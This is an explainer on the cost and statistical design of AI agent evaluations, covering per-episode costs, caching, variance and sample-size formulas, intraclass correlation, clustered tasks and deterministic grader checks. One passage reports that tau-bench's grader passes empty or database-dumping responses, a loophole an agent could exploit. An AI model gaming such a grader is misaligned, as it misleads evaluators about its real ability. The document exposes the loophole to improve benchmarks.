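# Cost-efficient design of agent evaluations: staged screening, adaptive allocation of episodes, and cheap models for estimating statistical power

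## What an agent evaluation costs and what the money buys

An agent evaluation measures how well a language model carries out multi-step tasks. The model receives an instruction, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or hits a limit. Companies run these evaluations to choose between models, and government institutes run them to find out what a new model can do. They cost much more than older tests, in which a model answered each question once. One attempt at one task can cost four cents or thirty dollars, depending on the model and the task, and a study may need thousands of attempts.

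### Tasks, episodes and arms

A task is one problem with a defined goal, such as a bug report and the code that contains the bug. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the graded outcome (many papers call it a rollout or a trajectory). The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. The grader determines whether the episode passed. It may be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a stored answer, or another language model that marks the result against a rubric.

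Agent evaluations compare arms. An arm is a model together with its scaffold and settings, so the same model with a higher token limit is a different arm. Language models sample their output partly at random, so an arm can pass a task in one episode and fail it in the next. Evaluators can measure this variation by running repeats, which are multiple episodes of the same arm on the same task.

Pass@1 is the average success rate on one try. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which an arm succeeds in all k tries. A high pass^k is much harder to achieve, because an arm that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row only about 33% of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses pass^5 as the headline score of its AA-AnalystAgent benchmark, which has 80 tasks with five attempts at each.

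The gap between an agent's single-run success rate and its eight-run consistency, the share of tasks it passes on all eight runs, depends on how success is spread over tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (EvalEval Coalition, Hugging Face, 2026) cites a fall from 60% to 25% between these two scores on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, the eight-run score would be below 2%, whereas if the agent always passed 60% of tasks and always failed the rest, it would stay at 60%. A score of 25% suggests a mixture of tasks that the agent passes reliably and tasks that it passes closer to half the time.

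### Standard error, significance and power

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of tasks of the same kind would give. If arm A passes 50 of 100 tasks and arm B passes 55 of another 100 tasks of the same kind, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each arm and about 7 points for the difference between them. The observed gap of 5 points is therefore smaller than its standard error.

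The significance level is the false-alarm rate the evaluator accepts, meaning the probability of reporting a difference when the two arms are equal. At the usual level of 5%, the evaluator in this study would need to observe a gap of about 14 points to report a difference. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists. If B really is 5 points better, a study of this size will detect it about one time in nine. Otherwise, the evaluator will have paid for 200 episodes and still be unable to tell the arms apart. Running both arms on the same tasks usually improves these odds, and the next section gives the formulas.

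### The bill

The cost of a study is a product with two additions:

**total cost = arms × tasks × repeats × cost per episode + grading + building and checking the tasks**

The best-known public figure for the cost of an agent evaluation comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University that runs many agents through one standard system. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 episodes across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 per episode.

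Grading costs almost nothing when unit tests do it, but grading with a model can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and Hugging Face puts the model calls for one agent at about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading with the small model o3-mini adds $66 per paper. Using the larger o1 instead would add about $830 per paper, or about $16,600 in all, roughly twice the cost of running the agent.

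Published accounts seldom report the labour cost of building tasks. Kapoor and colleagues mention that, before they built their system, setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week; writing new tasks presumably takes longer. Checking tasks by machine is cheap by comparison. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an audit by Claude Opus 4.7 cost roughly $0.60 per task on average. Skipping the checks can waste money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in the longer preprint of the leaderboard paper, describe spending $1,000 on one scaffold and then throwing the results away because they discovered that its prompt contained examples from the test set.

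### What drives the cost of an episode

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Agents use many tokens because the scaffold sends the whole history of the episode back to the model at every turn. For example, an episode might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and grow by 2,000 tokens per turn, with 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by tools. After 30 turns the history holds 70,000 tokens, but the model has processed 1.17 million input tokens. Doubling the episode to 60 turns raises that total to 4.14 million, about 3.5 times as many.

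Caching reduces this cost because the provider stores the part of the history it has already processed and charges less to read it again. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7's prices per million tokens as $5 for fresh input, $25 for output, $6.25 for writing to a five-minute cache and $0.50 for reading from it. At those prices, the 30-turn episode costs about $6.20 without caching and $1.35 with it, and the 60-turn episode costs about $3.60 with caching. Cache reads are the largest expense in both episodes when caching is used, although a token read from the cache costs a fiftieth as much as an output token.

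Real episodes show the same pattern. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, all with the same scaffold. When they broke down the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work. (They put the price of output at roughly 80 times that of a cached read. The 2026 prices in *TraceBench* (2026) give 50 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60 times for GPT-5.5, so it is worth taking the ratio from a current price list.)

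The scaffold determines how much text goes into the history and how much of it can be read from the cache. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), adding about 20,000 tokens of stored advice to a 12,000-token prompt raised input tokens by 85% but the cost of running the episodes by only 15%, because most of the added text was read from the cache. A scaffold that rewrites the start of its prompt at every turn would lose most of this discount, because providers match cached text from the beginning of the prompt.

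Even with everything fixed, the cost of an episode varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues found that the dearest of four repeats on a task cost about twice the cheapest on average, and in the extreme case used 30 times as many tokens. Human ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. The models' own forecasts were no better: they correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and they were systematically too low. Tasks that every model failed also consumed more tokens than tasks that every model solved, by about 2 million tokens for the model Kimi-K2. So a pilot on easy tasks will understate the bill for a hard benchmark. (A pilot is a small run made to find faults and to estimate cost and variance.)

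Every scaffold also stops an episode at some limit on tokens, turns or time, and the limit affects both the score and the cost. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software-engineering benchmarks by about 25%, and that around 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. The tokens needed rose with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A low limit therefore saves money mostly by cutting off the longest tasks, which the evaluation then records as failures.

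Bai and colleagues also found that on a given task the most expensive runs were no more accurate than those of middling cost. This need not conflict with the AISI result, since they looked at runs that happened to be long, often because the agent kept reopening and re-editing the same files, whereas AISI changed how long an agent could continue. Some long runs are stuck and others are nearly done, so a limit saves money on the first kind but cuts the second short.

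On benchmarks where the agent trains models, GPU time adds more to the cost than tokens do. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. That comes to 1,800 GPU-hours, or about $2,700 by Hugging Face's conversion, not counting the agent's own model calls.

### The public accounts

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the leaderboard's costs. A run here means one agent attempting every task in a benchmark once.

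| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Median cost per run | Dearest run | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Software issues | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| GAIA | Research questions | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| SciCode | Scientific code | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
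| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

The cheapest runs cost well under a dollar. Hugging Face lists one on SciCode at $0.12, four orders of magnitude less than the most expensive run on the leaderboard. Some of the higher figures overstate what anyone paid. The $2,829 for GAIA does not include caching discounts, and Kapoor and colleagues note that their costs for SWE-Agent, a scaffold for coding tasks, charge cached tokens at the full price. They also skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, so the leaderboard does not show the true upper end of costs.

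Ndzomga counts about $46,000 for 242 runs. This is a later count of the same leaderboard that produced the $40,000 figure, made by one of its co-authors after more runs had been added. The two totals are therefore one piece of evidence, although Hugging Face presents the second as an independent reproduction of the first.

Higher spending often did not come with a higher score. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and passed 40% of tasks, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and passed 42%. Kapoor and colleagues use this pair to show the effect of scaffolds, but the models differ too, so we cannot tell whether the model or the scaffold caused the ninefold gap in cost. The comparison also does not establish that the cheaper agent is better, because with 300 tasks and one episode each, the two-point difference is about half its standard error.

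Kapoor and colleagues say high costs forced them to rely on single runs for most evaluations on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The current page ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort first on the 50-task SWE-bench subset, at 72% for $464, and lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 68% for $1,351. The difference in their scores is two tasks. The $40,000 spent on the evaluations covered 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in the main analysis, but gave very little precision about any one of them. Hugging Face estimates that running every evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000, which is the original cost multiplied by eight. Nobody has done this, and it would be wasteful because repeats reduce the noise between runs but not the error from having only 50 tasks.

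All of these costs date from 2025. The paper uses September 2025 token prices, and the leaderboard, now at 26,597 episodes, has paused adding models while the team works on reliability. Newer figures cover other tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports $17.79 per task for that model at its highest effort setting on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office-style knowledge work, compared with $22.30 for Claude Fable 5. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had put Fable 5 above $31 and DeepSeek V4 Flash at about $0.04, roughly an 800-fold difference on the same benchmark. List prices per token have meanwhile fallen, by two thirds between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a low token price does not guarantee that an episode will be cheap.

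Running two arms on 100 tasks with five repeats per task takes 1,000 episodes. These would cost about $1,840 at the leaderboard's average cost per episode, $17,800 at the Opus 5 figure, and $40 at the DeepSeek figure.

### Why agent benchmarks are harder to shrink

Static question sets were expensive to run before agent evaluations were. Hugging Face estimates that HELM, a Stanford comparison of 30 language models in 42 test scenarios, cost roughly $100,000. It also reports that Perlitz and colleagues preserved nearly the same ranking with one hundredth to one two-hundredth of the compute. Other researchers used 100 of the 14,000 exam questions in MMLU to estimate scores on the full set with an error of about 2%. A few well-chosen items can stand in for the rest because thousands of items in a large question set separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way.

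For agents, the same account gives a saving of only 2 to 3.5 times. The figure rests on Ndzomga's rule for selecting tasks by difficulty, which removed 44% to 70% of them while keeping rankings largely intact. If all tasks cost the same, that is a saving of 1.8 to 3.3 times. The saving is modest partly because a benchmark of 50 tasks cannot shrink a hundredfold. The tasks also overlap less. Across the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between agents' results on one task and their results on another ran from 0.03 to 0.30, so a result on one task is little help in predicting the result on another. Run-to-run noise probably explains part of that low correlation, since most of the benchmarks had only one recorded episode per task. A new scaffold can also change which tasks are hard, so a subset chosen using old agents may suit new ones poorly.

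Both savings concern rankings of many models, some of which differ widely in performance. In the hardest of Ndzomga's tests, where the agents came from a scaffold absent from the selection data, even the best selection method misordered about one pair of agents in ten. Those pairs are likely to be the ones with similar performance, which are also the pairs that most paid comparisons try to rank.

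### The decision behind the budget

How much to spend, and on which term of the product, depends on the decision the evaluation will support. A team discarding the weakest of ten candidate arms can work from a rough ranking based on a few dozen tasks. A company about to let an agent handle refunds unsupervised cares about pass^k, so it has to pay for repeats. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do needs high token limits and would waste money on a precise average at a low limit.

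The most common case is a choice between two arms, often with different running costs. Before it sees any data, the team should choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change its decision. If it would pay for the more expensive arm only for a gain of at least ten percentage points in success rate, it has no reason to pay for a study that can detect a gain of two. The number of episodes needed depends on that smallest effect and on the noise in the outcomes.

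## How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose arm A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, arm B answers 52, and both always give the same answers. B is better on these questions, and repeating them would give the same scores. But B may be no better on another 100 questions of the same kind, because a gap of two can easily come from the choice of questions (example from Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

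An evaluator therefore has to decide which of two questions the study should answer. The same-task question is whether the difference would recur if both arms ran again on these tasks. It suits a company whose tasks are the complete list of jobs the agent will do. The new-task question is whether the difference would hold on other tasks of the same kind. It suits most benchmarks, because the agent will be used on tasks outside the test set. Answering it usually takes more data.

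### The variance of a difference

On each task i, an arm has a success probability p_i, the share of episodes it would pass in the long run. The true difference on that task is B's probability minus A's. The evaluator wants to estimate the effect, which is the average of these differences.

One source of error is run-to-run noise. A single pass/fail episode has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.25 when the arm passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. The within-task variance, σ², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the tasks and the two arms. Averaging k repeats divides this variance by k. Subtracting one arm's average from the other's adds their variances, so the noise in the measured difference on one task has variance 2σ²/k.

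The other source of error is the choice of tasks. B may gain 30 points on one task and lose 10 on another. The effect variance, τ², is the variance of the true difference from task to task. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks divides both terms by N:

**variance of the measured difference = (τ² + 2σ²/k) / N**

For the same-task question, the variance is **2σ²/(kN)**, with no τ² term because the tasks stay the same. More repeats can bring this variance as close to zero as the budget allows, but they can't reduce the new-task variance below τ²/N.

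This way of planning language model evaluations goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. Real benchmarks are seldom random draws, so "new tasks of the same kind" roughly means the tasks that the same people would have collected by the same procedure.

The formula holds for paired comparisons, in which both arms run on the same tasks. If each arm had its own tasks, one might get the easier set. Let v be the variance of each arm's success probabilities across tasks, assumed equal for both arms, and let r be the correlation between the two arms' probabilities. A paired comparison has τ² = 2v(1 − r), and an unpaired one has 2v in place of τ². The same tasks tend to be hard for both arms, so r is usually positive. At r = 0.9, pairing removes nine tenths of this term without adding episodes.

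Wang measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. In the previous section's example, running both arms on the same 100 tasks would cut the standard error of the difference from about 7 points to about 5, and raise the chance of detecting a 5-point gap from one in nine to about one in six. That chance is still low, but pairing improves it as much as doubling the number of tasks would.

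### From variance to sample size

At the 5% two-sided level, an evaluator reports a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So the study needs a standard error of the smallest effect of interest divided by 2.8. With δ for that effect, as a fraction, this gives

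**N = 7.85 × (τ² + 2σ²/k) / δ²**

Halving δ quadruples the number of tasks. For the same-task question the formula reduces to kN = 15.7 × σ²/δ² episodes per arm.

In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark has 198 tasks, σ² is 1/6 and τ² is 1/9. Going from one repeat to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6. (The value of 1/9 comes from a slip. Miller derives it for two arms with a correlation of 0.5, which actually gives 1/12. His estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, in a case with no run-to-run noise, should therefore be 727.)

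A team may also want to switch to a cheaper arm if it is not much worse. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes a test for this decision with classifiers, called a noninferiority test. The team sets the largest loss it would accept and switches only if the data rule out a larger one. With a one-sided 5% level and two arms that are truly equal, the same formula applies, with 6.2 replacing 7.85 and the largest acceptable loss replacing δ.

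### The 60,000-episode study

These formulas require values for σ² and τ². Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured σ² directly on agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 episodes and 25.6 billion tokens.

The models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, a fuller one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training. Each model also ran at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over ten runs.

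| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

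The best and worst of the ten runs within a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A team that ran each arm once could therefore see a gain of two or three points between identical arms.

The standard deviation at temperature 0 was never lower than at the recommended temperature and was sometimes higher. The increases may be chance, because ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter. Runs still differ at temperature 0 because inference servers round numbers and group requests in ways that vary between runs, and one changed token alters everything the model writes afterwards. On a task from the Django web framework, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second run fixed the bug.

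Lowering the temperature also changed what the study measured, since DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller also argues against lowering it because doing so can increase the variance between tasks, which repeated runs of the same tasks cannot reduce. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a temperature of zero turns each into a certain pass or a certain failure, the run-to-run noise disappears but the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

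Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per arm and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. With two arms and 500 tasks, 9 runs per arm are 9,000 episodes, which would cost about $16,600 at the Princeton leaderboard's average of $1.84 per episode. Thirty-six runs per arm would cost about $66,000. Both run counts apply to the same-task question, because the calculation includes only the variation between runs on fixed tasks and omits τ².

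Their data also give σ². A run's score is the average of 500 outcomes, so its variance is σ²/500. Run scores have a standard deviation of 0.015, so σ² is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. As a check, Wang's results suggest a rule of thumb that σ² is about half of p(1 − p), where p is the arm's overall score. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the rule gives 0.113. The first estimate uses only the scores of whole runs. A team with the result of every episode should instead compute the variance on each task and average over tasks, which uses far more of the data. In Wang's simulation with 100 tasks and five repeats, the run-score estimate had about 500 times the variance of the task-level one.

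This section uses SWE-bench Verified only to measure noise. OpenAI withdrew it as a measure of coding ability in February 2026, after an audit found that some tests reject correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Both faults probably lower σ² by pushing success probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a benchmark of the same difficulty without them could be noisier.

### How much the effect varies between tasks

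There is less evidence on τ². Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point, and found that the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run noise. In terms of variance, τ² was about 2σ²/36, or 0.006 if σ² is 0.11. Averaging is very effective when most of the error is run-to-run noise. When Wang averaged results over five consecutive training checkpoints, the difference between the two models rose from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

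Those two models were closely related. Arms with different scaffolds, or with models from different companies, probably do well on different tasks, which would make τ² larger. The planner has to estimate τ² from a pilot or from earlier results.

The variance of the measured differences across tasks overestimates τ², the variance of the true differences, because each measured difference includes run-to-run noise. The planner has to subtract the variance of that noise, which is the sum of the two arms' average within-task variances divided by k, the number of repeats per task. With five repeats, σ² of 0.11 and a true τ² of 0.006, the uncorrected estimate would be near 0.05, about eight times the true value. Adding tasks does not remove this error. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang's uncorrected estimates from five answers per question were still off by about 70% with 2,000 questions.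 The correction needs at least two repeats per task, which a cheaper model can sometimes supply, with risks that a later section covers.

The next table uses σ² = 0.11 and assumes τ² = 0.03, which brings the total for one episode per task to 0.25. This is in line with Wang's findings for arms that pass about half their tasks.

| Tasks | Repeats | Episodes, both arms | Smallest detectable difference, same tasks | Smallest detectable difference, new tasks |
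|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 18.6 points | 19.8 points |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 5 | 5,000 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Ten runs on 500 tasks can detect a 2-point difference on those tasks, as Bjarnason and colleagues say. For new tasks, the smallest difference that 500 tasks can detect at this τ² is about 2.2 points, however many times each task is repeated. If τ² were 0.006, that minimum would be about 1 point.

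### New tasks or more repeats

Three of the designs in the table use 1,000 episodes. They are equally good for the same-task question, but for the new-task question, 500 tasks run once each are clearly better than 50 tasks run ten times each. The variance for the new-task question is τ²/N + 2σ²/E, where N is the number of tasks and E is the number of episodes per arm. When E is fixed, adding tasks lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. So if extra tasks cost nothing, the best design uses as many tasks as possible and runs each one once.

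Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for a single arm in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They calculate that, with 400 episodes, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each. On their assumptions, running 400 tasks once each would nearly halve the standard error of the 100-task design.

Tasks are often not free. If a task costs c_t to build and an episode costs c_e, each task in a two-arm study costs c_t + 2k × c_e. The best k is the one that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget, which is the same as making this product as small as possible:

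(τ² + 2σ²/k) × (c_t + 2k × c_e)

When the product is multiplied out, one term grows with k (2k × τ² × c_e) and one shrinks with it (2σ² × c_t / k). Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

**k = √( (c_t × σ²) / (c_e × τ²) )**

For example, suppose a specialist writes tasks at $200 each, episodes cost $1.84, and the variances are those in the table. The best k is then about 20. If episodes cost $17.79, as Claude Opus 5's did on AA-Briefcase, the best k is about 6. If the tasks already exist and the only other cost per task is a $0.60 automated audit, the best k is 1. Small departures from the best k make little difference. In the $200 case, using 10 or 40 repeats instead of 20 raises the cost of the same precision by about 10%, but using only one makes it about four and a half times as expensive.

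Repeats are also justified when the benchmark has no more tasks or when the decision depends on pass^k. To estimate σ² and τ², the team needs two or more repeats on at least some tasks. The number of repeats can vary across tasks, and a later section explains how to divide them.

### The intraclass correlation study

Mustahsan and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in a single arm's results comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs of the same task. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions in GAIA, a set of research questions at three levels of difficulty. They did the same with eight model set-ups on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents.

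Their measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the between-task variance divided by the sum of between-task and within-task variance. An ICC of 1 means that the task fully determines the outcome, and an ICC of 0 means that every task has the same success probability, so all the variation is run-to-run noise. The last column here is calculated from the two before it.

| Questions | Model, with search | Accuracy | Between-task variance | ICC | Implied σ² |
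|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
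| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The implied σ² ranges from 0.04 to 0.09, somewhat below the 0.11 from SWE-bench Verified. Some of this variance comes from outside the agent, because another model, o4-mini, graded the answers, and runs that hit a two-minute timeout counted as failures.

A low ICC can reflect little variation between tasks rather than an inconsistent agent. Mustahsan and colleagues read it as a sign of inconsistency, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. On GAIA level 3, GPT-4o has half the ICC of GPT-5, which they take to mean that its single-run results are unreliable. But its run-to-run variance is also less than half of GPT-5's. Its ICC is low because it fails nearly every question, so its scores vary little between tasks. Planning a comparison requires the run-to-run variance σ², which can be calculated from the ICC only if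 the between-task variance is also known.

They also report that the ICC stabilizes after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Most of the drift before that seems to come from the bias described above for τ². They compute between-task variance as the plain variance of the question averages, which includes σ²/k of noise. If this bias explained all of the drift, GPT-5's ICC on level 1 should be 0.80 with two runs per question, and the study reports 0.797. With the correction, far fewer runs would be enough.

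Readers should not copy the paper's formula for the standard error of a score, because it treats all runs of all questions as independent, so 50 questions run 64 times would count as 3,200 observations. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, the formula would give a margin of about 1.5 points either side. The paper reports a margin of 8.5 points, which matches a calculation from the 50 question averages.

### Tasks that share a source

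The formulas so far treat tasks as independent, but many tasks are related because benchmark builders take several from one code repository or generate many variants from one template. If m tasks come from each source and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on tasks from the same source, the variance of a score is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would produce the same variance.

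Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well earlier results predict this loss. On GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites school mathematics questions with new names and numbers, ρ was 0.74. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 12 repositories, ρ was typically only 0.03 to 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories lost no precision.

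These figures are for the score of a single arm. In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the arms' score differences on tasks from the same source, and it is probably smaller when the arms are similar. Qiu found that ρ on SWE-bench fell to about 0.012 after he adjusted for task difficulty, and pairing also removes much of the effect of difficulty. But ρ could still be large if, for example, one scaffold worked unusually well on Django tasks and they made up half the benchmark.

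Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the evaluation's own results to estimate the effect of shared sources. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. But they need many sources. Qiu tried the equivalent method of resampling whole repositories, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from ten earlier submissions restored coverage to 94–95%.

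### Small benchmarks

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, which describes averages well when there are many tasks. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Clustered intervals also failed. The approximation gives an arm that passes 20 out of 20 tasks an interval of zero width, as if its success were certain.

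For a single arm, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics packages include. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The sample-size formula is still good enough for planning, since uncertainty about τ² usually matters more than an error of this size. With 50 tasks, though, the team should treat the formula's result as a minimum.

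For two arms with one episode per task, the exact sign test avoids the approximation. It ignores the tasks on which the arms agree and treats the rest as coin tosses. For example, the top two entries on the leaderboard's 50-task SWE-bench subset are two tasks apart. If they disagree on 12 tasks, the split is 7 to 5, and two equal arms would produce a split at least that uneven about 77% of the time. Significance at the 5% level would require a split of at least 10 to 2, a gap of 16 percentage points.

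## Checks that need no model

The sample-size formulas assume that the grader scores correctly and that each arm runs as configured. If either assumption is false, more episodes only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A team can find many of these faults before paying for any episodes.

A deterministic check tests the environment, the grader or the prompt pipeline (the software that assembles each request to the model) on a case with a known correct answer. It makes no model calls or replaces the model with a script, so it takes only seconds of computing time. Checks of the grader should run first, because every later result depends on the grader.

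### Reference solutions and empty attempts

Most benchmarks store a reference solution for each task, such as the bug fix that a project's maintainers merged. The first check submits this solution to the grader in place of an agent's work. If it fails, the task, the environment or the grader is broken. The second check submits an empty attempt, which must fail.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran both checks while building a local test system for a competition in which small models repair software. Of 653 candidate tasks, 580 loaded. The reference patch passed on all 580, and the empty patch passed on one, which Nguyen removed. Repeating many of these checks on other machines or under other software versions gave the same result in all 1,016 repeated cases. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and checked each other's work, while a human approved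 machine use and releases, so results described as "verified" in this record may not have been checked by a person.

Both checks test only the grader, not the environment the agent works in. The reference patch would still pass if the agent's command line had the wrong version of Python.

The results can also go out of date. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied their checklist for agent benchmarks to ten of them. They found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which tests computer use, had broken because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. They recommend an automatic solver for each task, and a team whose tasks depend on live websites should rerun the solvers just before the paid run.

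The original τ-bench is the best-known benchmark to fail the empty-attempt check. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent returning empty responses therefore scores 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that instead puts the whole database in its reply scores 40%, because it also passes a few other tasks where the grader only searches the reply for certain text.

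On these tasks an empty attempt leaves the database in the right state, so the team can't just delete every task that an empty attempt passes. The team could require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer about the rule. Failing that, it should report the do-nothing score next to the other scores. Otherwise an arm that gives up easily can look better than one that tries and makes mistakes.

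### Scripted agents

The simplest use of a scripted agent, which makes a fixed list of tool calls, is to confirm that the browser opens, the files exist and the required libraries load. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks after the paid runs. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable library, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. (Hugging Face misreports this as 40% of all runs.) Some of these episodes were probably infrastructure failures, meaning that the server, sandbox or grader, not the agent, ended them. A scripted run could have found the faults that recur every time.

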